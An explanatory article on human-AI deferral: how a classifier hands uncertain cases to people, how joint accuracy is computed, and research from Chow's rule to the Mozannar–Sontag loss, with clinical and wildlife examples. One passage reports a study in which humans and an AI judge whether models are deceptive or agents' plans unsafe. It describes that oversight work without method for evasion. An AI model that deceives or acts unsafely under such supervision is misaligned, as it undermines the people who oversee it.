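# Human-AI team accuracy when the AI defers uncertain cases to people

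## What deferral is and how team accuracy is counted

An AI system that classifies or judges cases can answer the ones where it is likely to be right and leave the others to a person. Machine-learning researchers call this deferral. People and machines often make different mistakes, so a sensible division of the cases may produce fewer errors than either would make alone, though a poor division can produce more. The outcome depends on how well the AI separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and on how accurately people judge the cases they receive.

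Utah has been testing such a division on repeat prescriptions since January 2026. An AI system built by Doctronic gathers information from a patient who wants to renew a prescription, then either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians who reviewed the recommendations agreed with 91% of them. They considered 69% of the escalations justified and 31% overly cautious, so by their judgment nearly 9 of every 100 requests went to a physician unnecessarily. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

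### The terms and the two set-ups

Deferral, in the strict sense, means that the AI gives no answer on a case and leaves the decision to a person. The deferral rate is the share of all cases it hands over (28% in Utah), and coverage is the share it answers (72%). Abstention is a broader term for the AI declining to answer, whether or not a person is there to take the case. For example, a mail-sorting machine abstains when it drops an illegible envelope into a bin, but this counts as deferral only if a clerk is there to read the address.

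Joint accuracy is the share of all final decisions that are right, whoever made them. The Utah figures measure agreement instead, and a physician and an AI system can agree on a wrong answer. Physicians also disagree among themselves. According to slides from the State of Utah, the reviewers agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. Measuring accuracy requires an independent source for the right answer, such as a tissue sample or what later happened to the patient.

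A human-AI pair achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than the better of the two working alone. A mediocre physician paired with an excellent AI system will probably be more accurate than before, but the pair would still fall short of complementarity if it were less accurate than the AI alone, as it may be.

Most deferral systems decide which cases to hand over by looking at the probability the AI assigns to its own answer. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are correct. Calibration lets a designer estimate the AI's accuracy in any confidence band from the probabilities alone. Choosing which cases to defer does not strictly require calibration, because a cut-off depends only on how the answers are ranked. A system whose probabilities are all too high can still rank its answers correctly from least to most likely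 to be right.

Deployments differ in how they use the answers the AI does give. In the automated set-up, those answers are final and the person decides only the deferred cases. In the advisory set-up, the person decides every case and sees the AI's answer where there is one. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) makes the same distinction with examples from practice. A judge who consults a risk score is using it as advice, whereas a social-media platform that lets an algorithm remove obvious violations and sends everything else to human moderators has automated part of the job.

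People can make two kinds of error in the advisory set-up. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting its right answers or giving them too little weight. In the automated set-up, the AI's answers take effect without review, so people can't make either error with those answers, but they also can't catch the AI's mistakes beforehand.

Utah's pilot is moving from one set-up to the other. In its first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, so the system is an adviser even on the 72% of cases where it recommends renewal. In the second phase, the company will check only a 10% sample of cases. A newer Utah pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams, is making a similar change. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing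 Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them. The weekly reviews can help measure accuracy but come too late to change the decisions, so those 400 patients are in an automated set-up when counting final decisions.

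### From the reject option to learning to defer

An early form of deferral appears in Chow (1957), which studied machines that read printed characters and assigned separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Chow's rule, published in 1970, sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and the penalty for a rejection at some smaller amount *c*. The machine should then answer only when its chance of being wrong is below *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies the rule to two possible labels with *c* = 0.2. The machine answers "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between.

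Chow's rule requires a penalty for rejection, and often nobody can say what it should be, as when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. Selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence passes a cut-off, replaces the penalty with a target that is easier to state. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains that the designer either chooses a coverage and minimizes the error rate on the answered cases, or chooses a tolerable error rate and maximizes coverage.

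Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took the second course with modern image classifiers. One of their networks sorted small photographs into ten categories and was right on about 93.5% of them. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, and their procedure found a confidence cut-off at which the network answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong, down from 6.5% when it answered all of them. But the 0.9% doesn't count the other 21% of the images. Going by the published figures, the network would have been wrong on roughly a quarter of those and right on the rest.

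Whether this matters depends on who handles the deferred cases. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, points out that under the selective-prediction measure, errors on the answered cases keep falling as the model answers fewer cases, so the best model appears to be one that never answers. In a clinic, such a model would send every patient to doctors, who also make mistakes.

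Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named in *Predict Responsibly*, takes those mistakes into account. It trains a system to choose between answering a case and handing it over, using data on how the person performs. In rejection learning, the older method, each answered case adds the model's error to the total that training tries to reduce, and each rejected case adds a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues made a small formal change, replacing the fixed penalty with the person's own loss on that case. They also proved that rejection learning is the special case of their method in which the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for somebody who never erred.

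Real people make more mistakes on some kinds of case than on others, and Madras and colleagues use melanoma to show why this matters. A model may be bad at recognising the rare form of the disease that lacks pigment, and a rejection rule would have it pass such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Deciding who should answer requires comparing the two error rates on the same kind of case, which the older rules could not do.

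### Counting the right answers

For the automated set-up, joint accuracy follows from elementary probability. Every case is either kept by the AI or deferred, so the right decisions are the AI's right answers on the kept cases plus the person's right answers on the deferred ones:

joint accuracy = coverage × AI accuracy on kept cases + deferral rate × human accuracy on deferred cases

Researchers usually express team accuracy in terms of errors. Mozannar and Sontag define a system loss that counts one for each kept case the classifier gets wrong and each deferred case the expert gets wrong. Subtracting the average loss from 1 gives the identity above. Konuk and colleagues add the model's errors to the doctors' errors at each level of coverage and plot the sum.

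In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, an AI is right on 80. It is right on 92% of the 60 cases where its confidence is high and 62% of the 40 where its confidence is low. A person is right on 70% of those 40 and would be right on 85% of the other 60 if asked.

| Expected right answers | AI alone | Person alone | AI keeps 60, person decides 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases the AI is sure of | 55.2 | 51.0 | 55.2 |
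| 40 cases the AI is unsure of | 24.8 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| All 100 cases | 80.0 | 79.0 | 83.2 |

The pair reaches 83.2%, against 80% for the AI and 79% for the person, so this is complementarity. The whole improvement over the AI comes from the 40 deferred cases, where 28 right answers replace 24.8. A person who was right on only 58% of them would drag the total down to 78.4%, below the AI working alone. (The next section takes up the general rule for which cases to hand over.)

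The person's 85% accuracy on the easy cases also matters, although it does not enter the identity. If the person had been right on 95% of those cases, the person alone would have scored 85% overall, and the pair would still have scored 83.2%. Using the AI would then save labour but reduce accuracy, and a study that compared the pair only with the AI would not reveal the reduction.

The gain also depends on the AI's confidence being informative. If its confidence were random, the 60 kept cases would be a random draw. The AI would be right on 80% of them and the person on 79% of the remainder, for a total of 79.6%, the weighted average of the two. Konuk and colleagues show the same point in a graph. With random confidence scores, the joint system's error rate moves in a straight line from the doctors' rate to the model's as coverage rises. It can fall below both rates only if the scores sort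 the cases usefully.

A low deferral rate limits how much any person can add to the team's accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a deferral system to tell whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contain an animal. The system deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images, or roughly 1%. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so the system was good at selecting images the AI was more likely to get wrong. But even a person who made no mistakes could have corrected only about 550 errors, leaving more than 3,000 in the kept images, which nobody would check. The designers had a good reason to defer so little, since they estimated that a month's deferred images would take at most about 3 hours of human time, against some 300 hours for all the images.

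The arithmetic changes in the advisory set-up, where the person also makes the final decision on the 60 kept cases. The AI's accuracy on those cases is replaced by the accuracy of a person who has seen the AI's answer. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and the person wrongly overrules one in ten of the AI's right answers but catches half of its wrong ones. The person loses 5.5 of the 55.2 right answers and gains 2.4, leaving about 52.1. Joint accuracy falls from 83.2% to about 80.1%, which removes nearly all of the benefit, even though the AI, the cut-off and the person's skill on the deferred cases are unchanged. A person who caught most of the errors and overruled few right answers would raise joint accuracy above 83.2%. A figure measured in one set-up is therefore a poor forecast for the other, and can be too high or too low.

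Even in the automated set-up, two facts about the person must be measured. One is how hard the deferred cases are for people. Using the person's overall accuracy instead, which is the number most likely to be on file, will probably overstate the team's accuracy wherever cases that confuse the machine also confuse people. In the worked example, this would mean using 79% instead of 70%, which gives a joint accuracy of 86.8% and more than doubles the apparent gain over the AI. Konuk and colleagues had 66 doctors assess ultrasound images of ovarian tumours and found that the doctors' error rate rose as the model's certainty fell. The doctors still did better than the model on the least certain cases, so deferral helped, but they did worse on those cases than their own average.

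The other is whether people behave the same way once they know that an AI is involved. Designers commonly estimate human accuracy from old records of people working alone, and Bondi and colleagues observe that most earlier research assumed that nothing changes. Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Participants were right about deferred wildlife images 58.4% of the time when they saw no message about the AI, and 61.9% of the time when a message told them that the AI had deferred. The same 3.5-point difference on the 40 deferred cases in the worked example would change joint accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, a little under half of the pair's gain over the AI.

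## When handing a case over raises accuracy

If the AI would get a case right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, handing the case over changes the expected number of right answers by *h* − *a*. The designer can therefore decide each case separately, handing it over if *h* is larger and leaving it with the AI if *a* is larger. This gives the highest possible expected accuracy, because reassigning any case would not make a right answer more likely.

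Okati, De and Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that, for any given model, the best policy is to hand over the cases where the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a threshold. If accuracy is the measure and the person has unlimited time, the threshold is zero. If the person has time for only 10% of the cases, the threshold rises until only the 10% with the largest differences qualify.

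Both chances depend on what the designer knows when dividing the work. If the designer knows only the AI's confidence, *a* and *h* are the AI's and the person's accuracies on all cases with that confidence. More information can change the decision, as with the unpigmented melanomas that Madras and colleagues described.

The rule does not use the person's average accuracy. It may assign a large share of the cases to someone who is less accurate than the AI on average, and none to someone whose average is fairly good.

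### A model with evenly spread confidence

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, its confidence is calibrated, and every level of confidence between 0.5 (a coin toss) and 1 is equally common. The AI alone scores 75%, the midpoint of that range. A person is right on 70% of cases, however confident the AI is. Going by the averages, the AI should keep everything. But the person is the better bet wherever the AI's confidence is below 0.70, and those cases make up (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 40% of the total. The AI keeps the cases with confidence between 0.70 and 1, where it averages 85%:

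joint accuracy = 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.79

The AI would have averaged 60% on the deferred cases, so a person who is 10 points more accurate on that 40% of the work raises overall accuracy by 4 points. Deferring more than 40% of cases reduces this gain. Joint accuracy is 78% at a deferral rate of 60% and 75% at a rate of 80%, the same as the AI alone.

The assumption that the person does equally well on every case is convenient but not very realistic, because some cases, such as blurred photographs, are hard for both the person and the AI. Suppose instead that the person's accuracy rises in a straight line from 60% where the AI is at chance to 80% where the AI is certain. The person's average is still 70%, but the person is now more accurate than the AI only when the AI's confidence is below two-thirds. This covers 33% of the cases, and the person's average advantage on them is 5 points.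 Joint accuracy is 76.7%, so the gain over the AI alone has fallen from 4 points to 1.7, even though neither party's overall accuracy has changed.

The table varies the slope further while holding the person's average at 70%. (A later section varies the average itself and follows the best deferral rate as it moves.)

| Person's accuracy where the AI is at chance | Person's accuracy where the AI is certain | Best deferral rate | Joint accuracy |
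|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 43% | 81.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | 79.0% |
| 60% | 80% | 33% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 0% | 75.0% |

In the last row the person never has a better chance than the AI, and the designer should defer nothing.

A designer who knows only the 70% average will set the cut-off at 0.70, defer 40% of the cases and expect the pair to reach 79% accuracy. If the third row is correct, the pair will reach 76.6%. Nearly all of this 2.4-point shortfall comes from the forecast being too high. The misplaced cut-off lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, because the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right on the extra cases it defers.

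### Physicians and an AI reading the same X-rays

Acute respiratory distress syndrome is a form of lung failure that kills about 40% of the people who develop it, and physicians often disagree about whether a chest X-ray shows it. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, compared nine physicians with an AI model on 414 X-rays from 115 patients at the University of Michigan. They scored each physician against the majority view of the other physicians, and scored the AI against the same majority view for comparison. They counted the AI as uncertain when it gave a probability of the syndrome between 0.357 and 0.643, and a physician as uncertain when the physician chose one of the two middle ratings on an eight-step scale.

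| Images | Share of all images | Physicians' accuracy (95% interval) | AI's accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.808 (0.767–0.850) | 0.847 (0.806–0.887) |
| AI uncertain | 20.8% | 0.698 (0.623–0.767) | 0.596 (0.498–0.695) |
| Physician uncertain | 5.6% | 0.626 (0.500–0.744) | 0.794 (0.694–0.917) |
| At least two other physicians dissented from the majority | 25% | 0.702 (0.606–0.802) | 0.678 (0.600–0.754) |

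As the second row shows, the images that left the AI uncertain were also harder for physicians, who scored 11 points below their own average on them. The AI's score fell by 25 points, though, so physicians were more accurate on these images and it made sense to defer to them. The AI was more accurate on images where a physician was uncertain, and both were uncertain on only 1.7% of images.

When the AI decided the images it was sure of and a physician decided the rest, joint accuracy was 0.869 (0.835–0.903). The figures in the table give almost the same result, since 0.847 + 0.208 × (0.698 − 0.596) = 0.868. Replacing 0.698, the physicians' accuracy on the deferred images, with their overall accuracy of 0.808 would give 0.891, twice the gain. When physicians read every image and passed the ones they were unsure of to the AI, joint accuracy was only 0.824 (0.781–0.862). Physicians were seldom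 unsure, and for a few of them confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

These results support the case-by-case rule but do not settle how large the benefit is. The two intervals in the second row overlap, and the pair's interval overlaps with the AI's for most of its length. The pair was more accurate than eight of the nine physicians alone, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. The reference answers came from a majority vote of physicians, so some apparent errors on contested images may be errors in the vote. Farzaneh and colleagues simulated deferral by combining readings the physicians had already made, so no physician read a case knowing that the AI had been unsure about it.

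### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

The Michigan researchers could work out who should read which images because they had both parties' readings and a reference answer for the same images. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved that without such data, good confidence scores from both the person and the AI cannot guarantee even a modest result.

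Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Two or more calibrated parties each state a probability that the answer is yes. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns those probabilities into one answer, using no randomness and no other information about the case. One such strategy is to average the probabilities and round the result. Another is to defer to the person whenever the AI's probability is close to 0.5.

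A strategy is *reliable* if, in every possible collection of cases, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same party's answer, except possibly where that party states exactly 0.5 or another party states exactly 0 or 1. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Any strategy that draws on both parties beyond these exceptions will therefore be less accurate than either party alone in some collection of cases.

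In this example with invented numbers, an AI and a person each look at 100 cases, and each states either 0.8 or 0.4. The last two columns show two ways the true answers could turn out.

| AI's probability | Person's probability | Cases | True answer is yes, version A | True answer is yes, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
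| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

In both versions, each party gives a 0.8 probability of yes on 50 cases, 40 of which are yes, and a 0.4 probability on the other 50, 20 of which are yes. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated. Each alone would answer yes to the first 50 and no to the rest, and get 70% right.

The AI now keeps the 50 cases where its probability is 0.8 and defers the 50 where it is 0.4, since 0.4 is closer to 0.5. It gets 40 of its 50 right in either version. In version B, the person gets 40 of the deferred cases right, so the pair scores 80%. In version A, the person gets only 20 right, so the pair scores 60%, which is worse than either would score alone. Averaging the two probabilities, or following whoever is more confident, gives the same answers and scores.

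The designer cannot tell the two versions apart from the stated probabilities, because the overall accuracies and the frequency of each combination of probabilities are the same in both. The general proof relies on this ambiguity. If a strategy sometimes departs from each party's answer, then for each party one can construct a collection of cases in which departing from that party is a mistake and the strategy is no more accurate than any other party. Mixing these collections in equal parts produces a collection in which the strategy is less accurate than every party.

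The exception for certainty lets one party make the decisions while another overrides only when it is certain. Peng and colleagues give the example of automated line calls in tennis. When a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 1, the answer is always yes, whatever the others know. A probability of 0.95 doesn't qualify, because it is an average over many cases, and the cases where the other party disagrees may be the 5% where the answer is no.

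Joint data, which records both parties' answers on the same cases along with the correct answers, removes the obstacle, and learning to defer depends on it. In version A, such data would show that the person is right on all 50 cases where the AI's confidence is 0.8, while the AI is right on 40. Where the AI's confidence is 0.4, the AI is right on 30 cases and the person on 20. The designer should therefore defer the cases where the AI is more confident and leave the others to the AI, which yields 80% accuracy. No one would find this policy by looking at the confidence scores.

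Independent errors can also make a team more accurate. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror when jurors err independently and each is right more than half the time. But people and AI systems often work from the same evidence, so a designer can't assume their errors are independent.

The theorem is about guarantees, not how often collaboration fails in practice. Version A is contrived, and the X-ray study shows that deferring uncertain cases can work well. The result also depends on measuring accuracy by counting right and wrong answers. Peng and colleagues note that if the measure is squared error, averaging the parties' probabilities is never worse than the worst party.

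### When both parties' answers are on record

Joint data makes it possible to divide cases well, but the available signals must indicate who is likely to be right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions about supervising AI systems, such as whether a model is being deceptive or an agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three people, who decided by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and a Sonnet model from Anthropic was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so an oracle that always picked the right answer when either side had it would score 78.0%.

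Even so, the human and the model were both wrong on 22% of the questions, more than the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and a Gemini model from Google. On this evidence, a person is a better partner for an AI system than a second AI system is.

The researchers then tried to close the gap between 65.3% and 78.0%. They fitted rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer on one part of the data, using several measures of confidence, and tested them on the rest. Across 260 configurations, the best rule in each scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone. Even that average overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers picked the best rule in each configuration by its test score.

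An oracle's score can be a misleading target. If two parties are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and nothing distinguishes one case from another, at least one of them is right on 91% of cases. An oracle would therefore score 91%, but no actual division of the cases can score above 70%. A designer can benefit from the parties' different mistakes only by predicting where each will make them. The signals for predicting this were weak in Shi and colleagues' data. They had also chosen tasks that were hard for AI models, so the results may not carry over to work where the AI's uncertainty is more informative.

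### Correlated errors and uncertainty about who is better

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) is a theoretical study of the advisory set-up, where somebody combines a person's answer and an AI's answer to the same case. It shows that complementarity, where the pair is more accurate than either party alone, depends on each being able to correct the other's errors. If the final decision follows the two parties whenever they agree, the pair beats the AI only if the person's right answers replace the AI's wrong ones more often than the person's wrong answers replace its right ones. The pair beats the person only if the same is true with the roles swapped, and complementarity requires both conditions.

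Campagner and colleagues describe the No Free Lunch theorem as a result about rules that use only the parties' overall accuracies. The theorem is stronger than that, because the strategies it covers can respond to the probabilities stated on each case. Their main conclusion, that a successful rule needs further information about the case, still holds. In seven clinical studies, they also found what they call a dominance trap, where people were discouraged from correcting an AI because of its large advantage, which prevented the pair from improving on it.

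Correlated errors do further damage when people don't allow for them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study correlation neglect, the habit of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. In their medical example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a physician and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. One alarm implies a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent alarms imply an 83.1% chance. But if both alarms came from the same shadow on the same scan, and the physician and the AI would always read it the same way, the chance would still be 6.5%. A physician who neglected the correlation would believe the chance was 83.1% and treat a patient who was probably healthy.

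They model this by letting the person and the AI draw on a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, τ, is 1 divided by the variance of a party's error. For a person who neglects the correlation, the expected squared error after seeing the AI's answer is

1/T + 2λτ_AI / T²

where T adds together the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, of the person's information and of the AI's. The first term is the error that the person would have if the sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap.

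If the overlap λ is below one half, even a weak AI improves the person's decisions. Above one half, a weak AI makes them worse, because the harm from double counting outweighs the little new information the AI adds. Suppose λ is two-thirds and the prior knowledge is as precise as the person's own information. Seeing the AI's answer then harms the person's decisions if the AI is less than two-thirds as precise as the person. When the AI's precision is between two-thirds and about 1.1 times the person's, the pair does better than either alone. Above that range, the AI does better without the person. If λ is above three-quarters, the pair never does better than both the AI alone and the person alone.

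Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually does better as AI improves, but this depends on people never learning to discount evidence they share with the AI. In their model, a person who correctly combined their own judgment with the AI's answer would always add some accuracy. Automation avoids counting the shared evidence twice because the person sees no AI answer on a deferred case, though shared evidence can still make the same cases hard for both.

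*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a person who sensibly combines their own judgment with an AI's predictions but doesn't know how good the AI is. This is common when the model or task is new. If the person knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any information that wasn't redundant would help. Without that knowledge, they need a rule that improves on their unaided judgment across every possibility. Such a rule exists if the AI's predictions are at least somewhat positively related to the truth and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's.

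The AI's prediction has less room to improve accuracy when its errors are positively correlated with the person's. Suppose the person believes that the covariance between the two parties' errors is at most γ, and that the covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth is at least δ. Let *v* be the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. In the basic version of the model, where errors follow a normal distribution, giving the AI's prediction positive weight is sure to help exactly when γ < δ × *v*. So the more the errors coincide, the better the AI or the worse the person must be, which brings the case for using the AI closer to a case for replacing the person.

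To see which situation is typical, Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.963 between their errors. Rescaling the human forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible gave a mean squared error of 0.154, and adding the model's forecasts left it at 0.154. The exact correlation deserves some caution because the human forecasts had an error of 0.514 before rescaling, while answering 50% to every question would score no worse than 0.25. Forecasters who hedge also have correlated errors almost automatically on yes-or-no questions, because the same outcome surprises them all.

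A second comparison used the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, with forecasts from the smaller GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was only 0.216, and adding the model reduced the error of the rescaled human forecasts from 0.00524 to 0.00510, a little under 3%. The researchers also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors differ from people's. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative. This was a contrarian prompt on the survey experiments, which moved the correlation to −0.338. The prompt raised the model's own error from 0.0285 to 0.0351 but lowered the combined error to 0.00490.

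## How a system learns which cases to hand over

Handing a case over raises accuracy when the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. For each new case, the system has to estimate both probabilities from past cases. Methods differ mainly in how much data about the person they use, from none to a record of the person's answers on thousands of cases.

### A confidence cut-off

The simplest method uses only the AI's output. For a yes-or-no question, the designer sets a lower and an upper limit on the AI's probability of yes, as in Chow's rule, and the AI defers cases whose probability falls between them. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) measures the AI's uncertainty as *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is its probability of yes. The uncertainty is 0.25 when *m* is 0.5 and 0.09 when *m* is 0.9. Deferring the cases with the highest uncertainty is the same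 as placing the two limits at equal distances from 0.5.

A designer can add such limits to a finished model without retraining it. Data on the person can help set them, and Madras and colleagues describe a version that chooses the limits to suit the whole team. Even then, the system treats two cases with the same confidence the same way, although the person may be good at one and bad at the other.

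### Separate estimates of human and AI error

Raghu and colleagues went further by estimating the doctors' errors as well as the AI's. They studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that is caused by high blood sugar and can lead to blindness. Their diagnostic network graded photographs of the back of the eye to determine whether the patient needed to see a specialist. They trained two other small networks, one to predict where the diagnostic network would be wrong and the other to predict where doctors would be. They ranked the photographs by how far the doctors' predicted error exceeded the AI's and gave the AI those at the top of the ranking.

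Both networks used disagreement as a proxy for error. The network for doctors learned to predict whether doctors would disagree with each other, and the network for the AI whether the AI would disagree with the doctors. If every doctor makes the same mistake on a photograph, they count as reliable on that photograph under the first proxy.

The researchers ran the test on a smaller set of photographs, each of which several doctors had discussed until they agreed on a grade. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors working alone and about 4% for the AI. Dividing the photographs between the doctors and the AI reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, even though only about 5% of the photographs were ones that doctors were more likely than the AI to grade correctly.

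The 3.5% gain came partly from choosing well between the AI and a doctor for each photograph, and partly from second opinions. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' readings fixed, so when the AI took half of the photographs, each of the others could have two readings instead of one.

Ranking the photographs by the AI's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the AI, though by less. With that ranking, the researchers could pick out a group of photographs, 35% of the total, on which the AI made no errors. With the two error predictors, they could pick out 44%. A hospital that considered an AI's mistakes much worse than a doctor's might still automate those cases, although making no errors on one test set doesn't prove that the AI's true error rate is zero. Accuracy improved considerably more when the researchers ranked the photographs by the actual difference in error,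 which they could calculate only because they had the agreed grades. They concluded that better predictions of who will err might help more than small improvements in diagnosis.

### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

In the method above, the diagnostic network stays the same whoever receives the deferred cases. Mozannar and Sontag give an example of how this can reduce the team's accuracy. Suppose there are two groups of patients, and the classifier can only draw one straight line between the sick and the healthy. A line that suits one group does not suit the other, so a classifier trained on everyone does badly on both. If the person is excellent on the larger group, the team would do better if the classifier ignored that group and fit the smaller one. The classifier can learn to do this only if its training takes the person into account.

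Madras and colleagues trained the two parts together. For each case, their network produces a prediction and a probability π of deferring. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

(1 − π) × AI's loss + π × person's loss

Suppose the AI's loss on a case is 0.9 and the person's is 0.3. If π is the probability of handing the case over, the total loss is 0.60 when π is 0.5 and 0.42 when π is 0.8. Training therefore raises π on this case. It also gives the AI's errors less weight where π is high, so the classifier learns mainly from the cases it is likely to keep.

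Madras and colleagues simulated the decision-makers in their experiments because real decision data was hard to get. When Mozannar and Sontag implemented the method themselves and tried it on small photographs, the system learned never to defer. A large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its loss on them falls close to zero while the person's loss stays the same. Training then favours the network over the person on every kind of photograph, including kinds the network will later get wrong.

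### The Mozannar–Sontag loss

Mozannar and Sontag's own method treats "defer" as one more label. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes gets an eleventh output, and the system defers when that output is the highest. Each output *i* produces a score *g*ᵢ, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*g*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*g*ⱼ)

For a training case whose right answer is *y* and on which the person answered *m*, the loss is

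L = −log *p*_y − 1[*m* = *y*] × log *p*_defer

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is zero if the right label has a share of 1 and grows as that share shrinks. In the second term, 1[*m* = *y*] equals 1 if the person was right and 0 if the person was wrong, so the term rewards a larger share for "defer" only when the person was right. The two terms compete in those cases because the shares have to add up to 1.

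Suppose the case is a photograph of a cat, the only labels are "cat" and "dog", and the network currently gives the shares in the first row below. The other rows show the shares after one training step, which changes each score in the direction that reduces the loss. (The step size here is 1, much larger than in practice.)

| | Cat | Dog | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
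| After the step, if the person answered "dog" | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| After the step, if the person answered "cat" | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

If the person was wrong, the step increases the share of the correct label and reduces the other two. If the person was right, the share of "defer" rises, the share of "dog" falls, and "cat" hardly changes.

Over many cases that look alike to the system, these steps balance out. Let η_y be the proportion of such cases whose right answer is *y*, and let *h* be the person's chance of being right on them. The average loss is lowest when

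*p*_y = η_y / (1 + *h*) and *p*_defer = *h* / (1 + *h*)

If 60% of photographs like this one show cats and the person labels 75% of such photographs correctly, the shares settle at 0.34 for "cat", 0.23 for "dog" and 0.43 for "defer". The system hands the case over, which is correct because the person is right 75% of the time and answering "cat" would be right only 60% of the time. All the shares have the same denominator, so comparing "defer" with the top label is always the same as comparing *h*, the person's accuracy, with the AI's best chance of being right.

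Mozannar and Sontag call the loss consistent, meaning that a system that minimises it makes the same decisions as one that directly minimises the team's errors. They use the loss as a substitute because the number of errors is very hard to minimise directly. That number usually stays the same when the scores change slightly and jumps when an answer switches, so a training algorithm can't use it to calculate how to adjust the scores.

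The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. With the straight-line classifier described earlier, training with a consistent loss can still divide cases poorly between the AI and people. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the Mozannar–Sontag loss and several of its successors lack a second property, called realizable consistency. Minimizing a loss with this property will find an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule if one exists among the models being considered.

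Mozannar and Sontag partly addressed the problem by adding an adjustable weight, α, to the first term for cases the person gets right. With α set to 0, the classifier itself trains only on the cases the person gets wrong. In 200 simulated trials with two groups and linear classifiers, this version was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than estimating human and AI error separately (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). With α at 0.5 or 1, the method only matched the accuracy of separate estimates.

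The advantage was smaller with more flexible networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag simulated people who knew some classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. Joint training beat separate estimates by about 1 point on average. With only 2,000 training photographs, its lead grew to 7.8 points (70.1% accuracy against 62.3%), partly because separate estimates require training two networks. On tweets that might contain hate speech, the two methods performed about equally well. Joint training therefore seems most useful when data is scarce or the model is too simple to learn the whole task.

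### Calibration, exact algorithms and scarce human labels

A designer can also use the "defer" share to estimate the person's chance of being right, for example to forecast joint accuracy. The share itself is lower than that chance. In the cat example it is 0.43, although the person is right 75% of the time. Dividing the share by 1 minus itself recovers the chance, since 0.43 / 0.57 is about 0.75. But a network that has not reached the ideal solution may give "defer" a share of 0.6, and the calculation then gives an impossible probability of 1.5.

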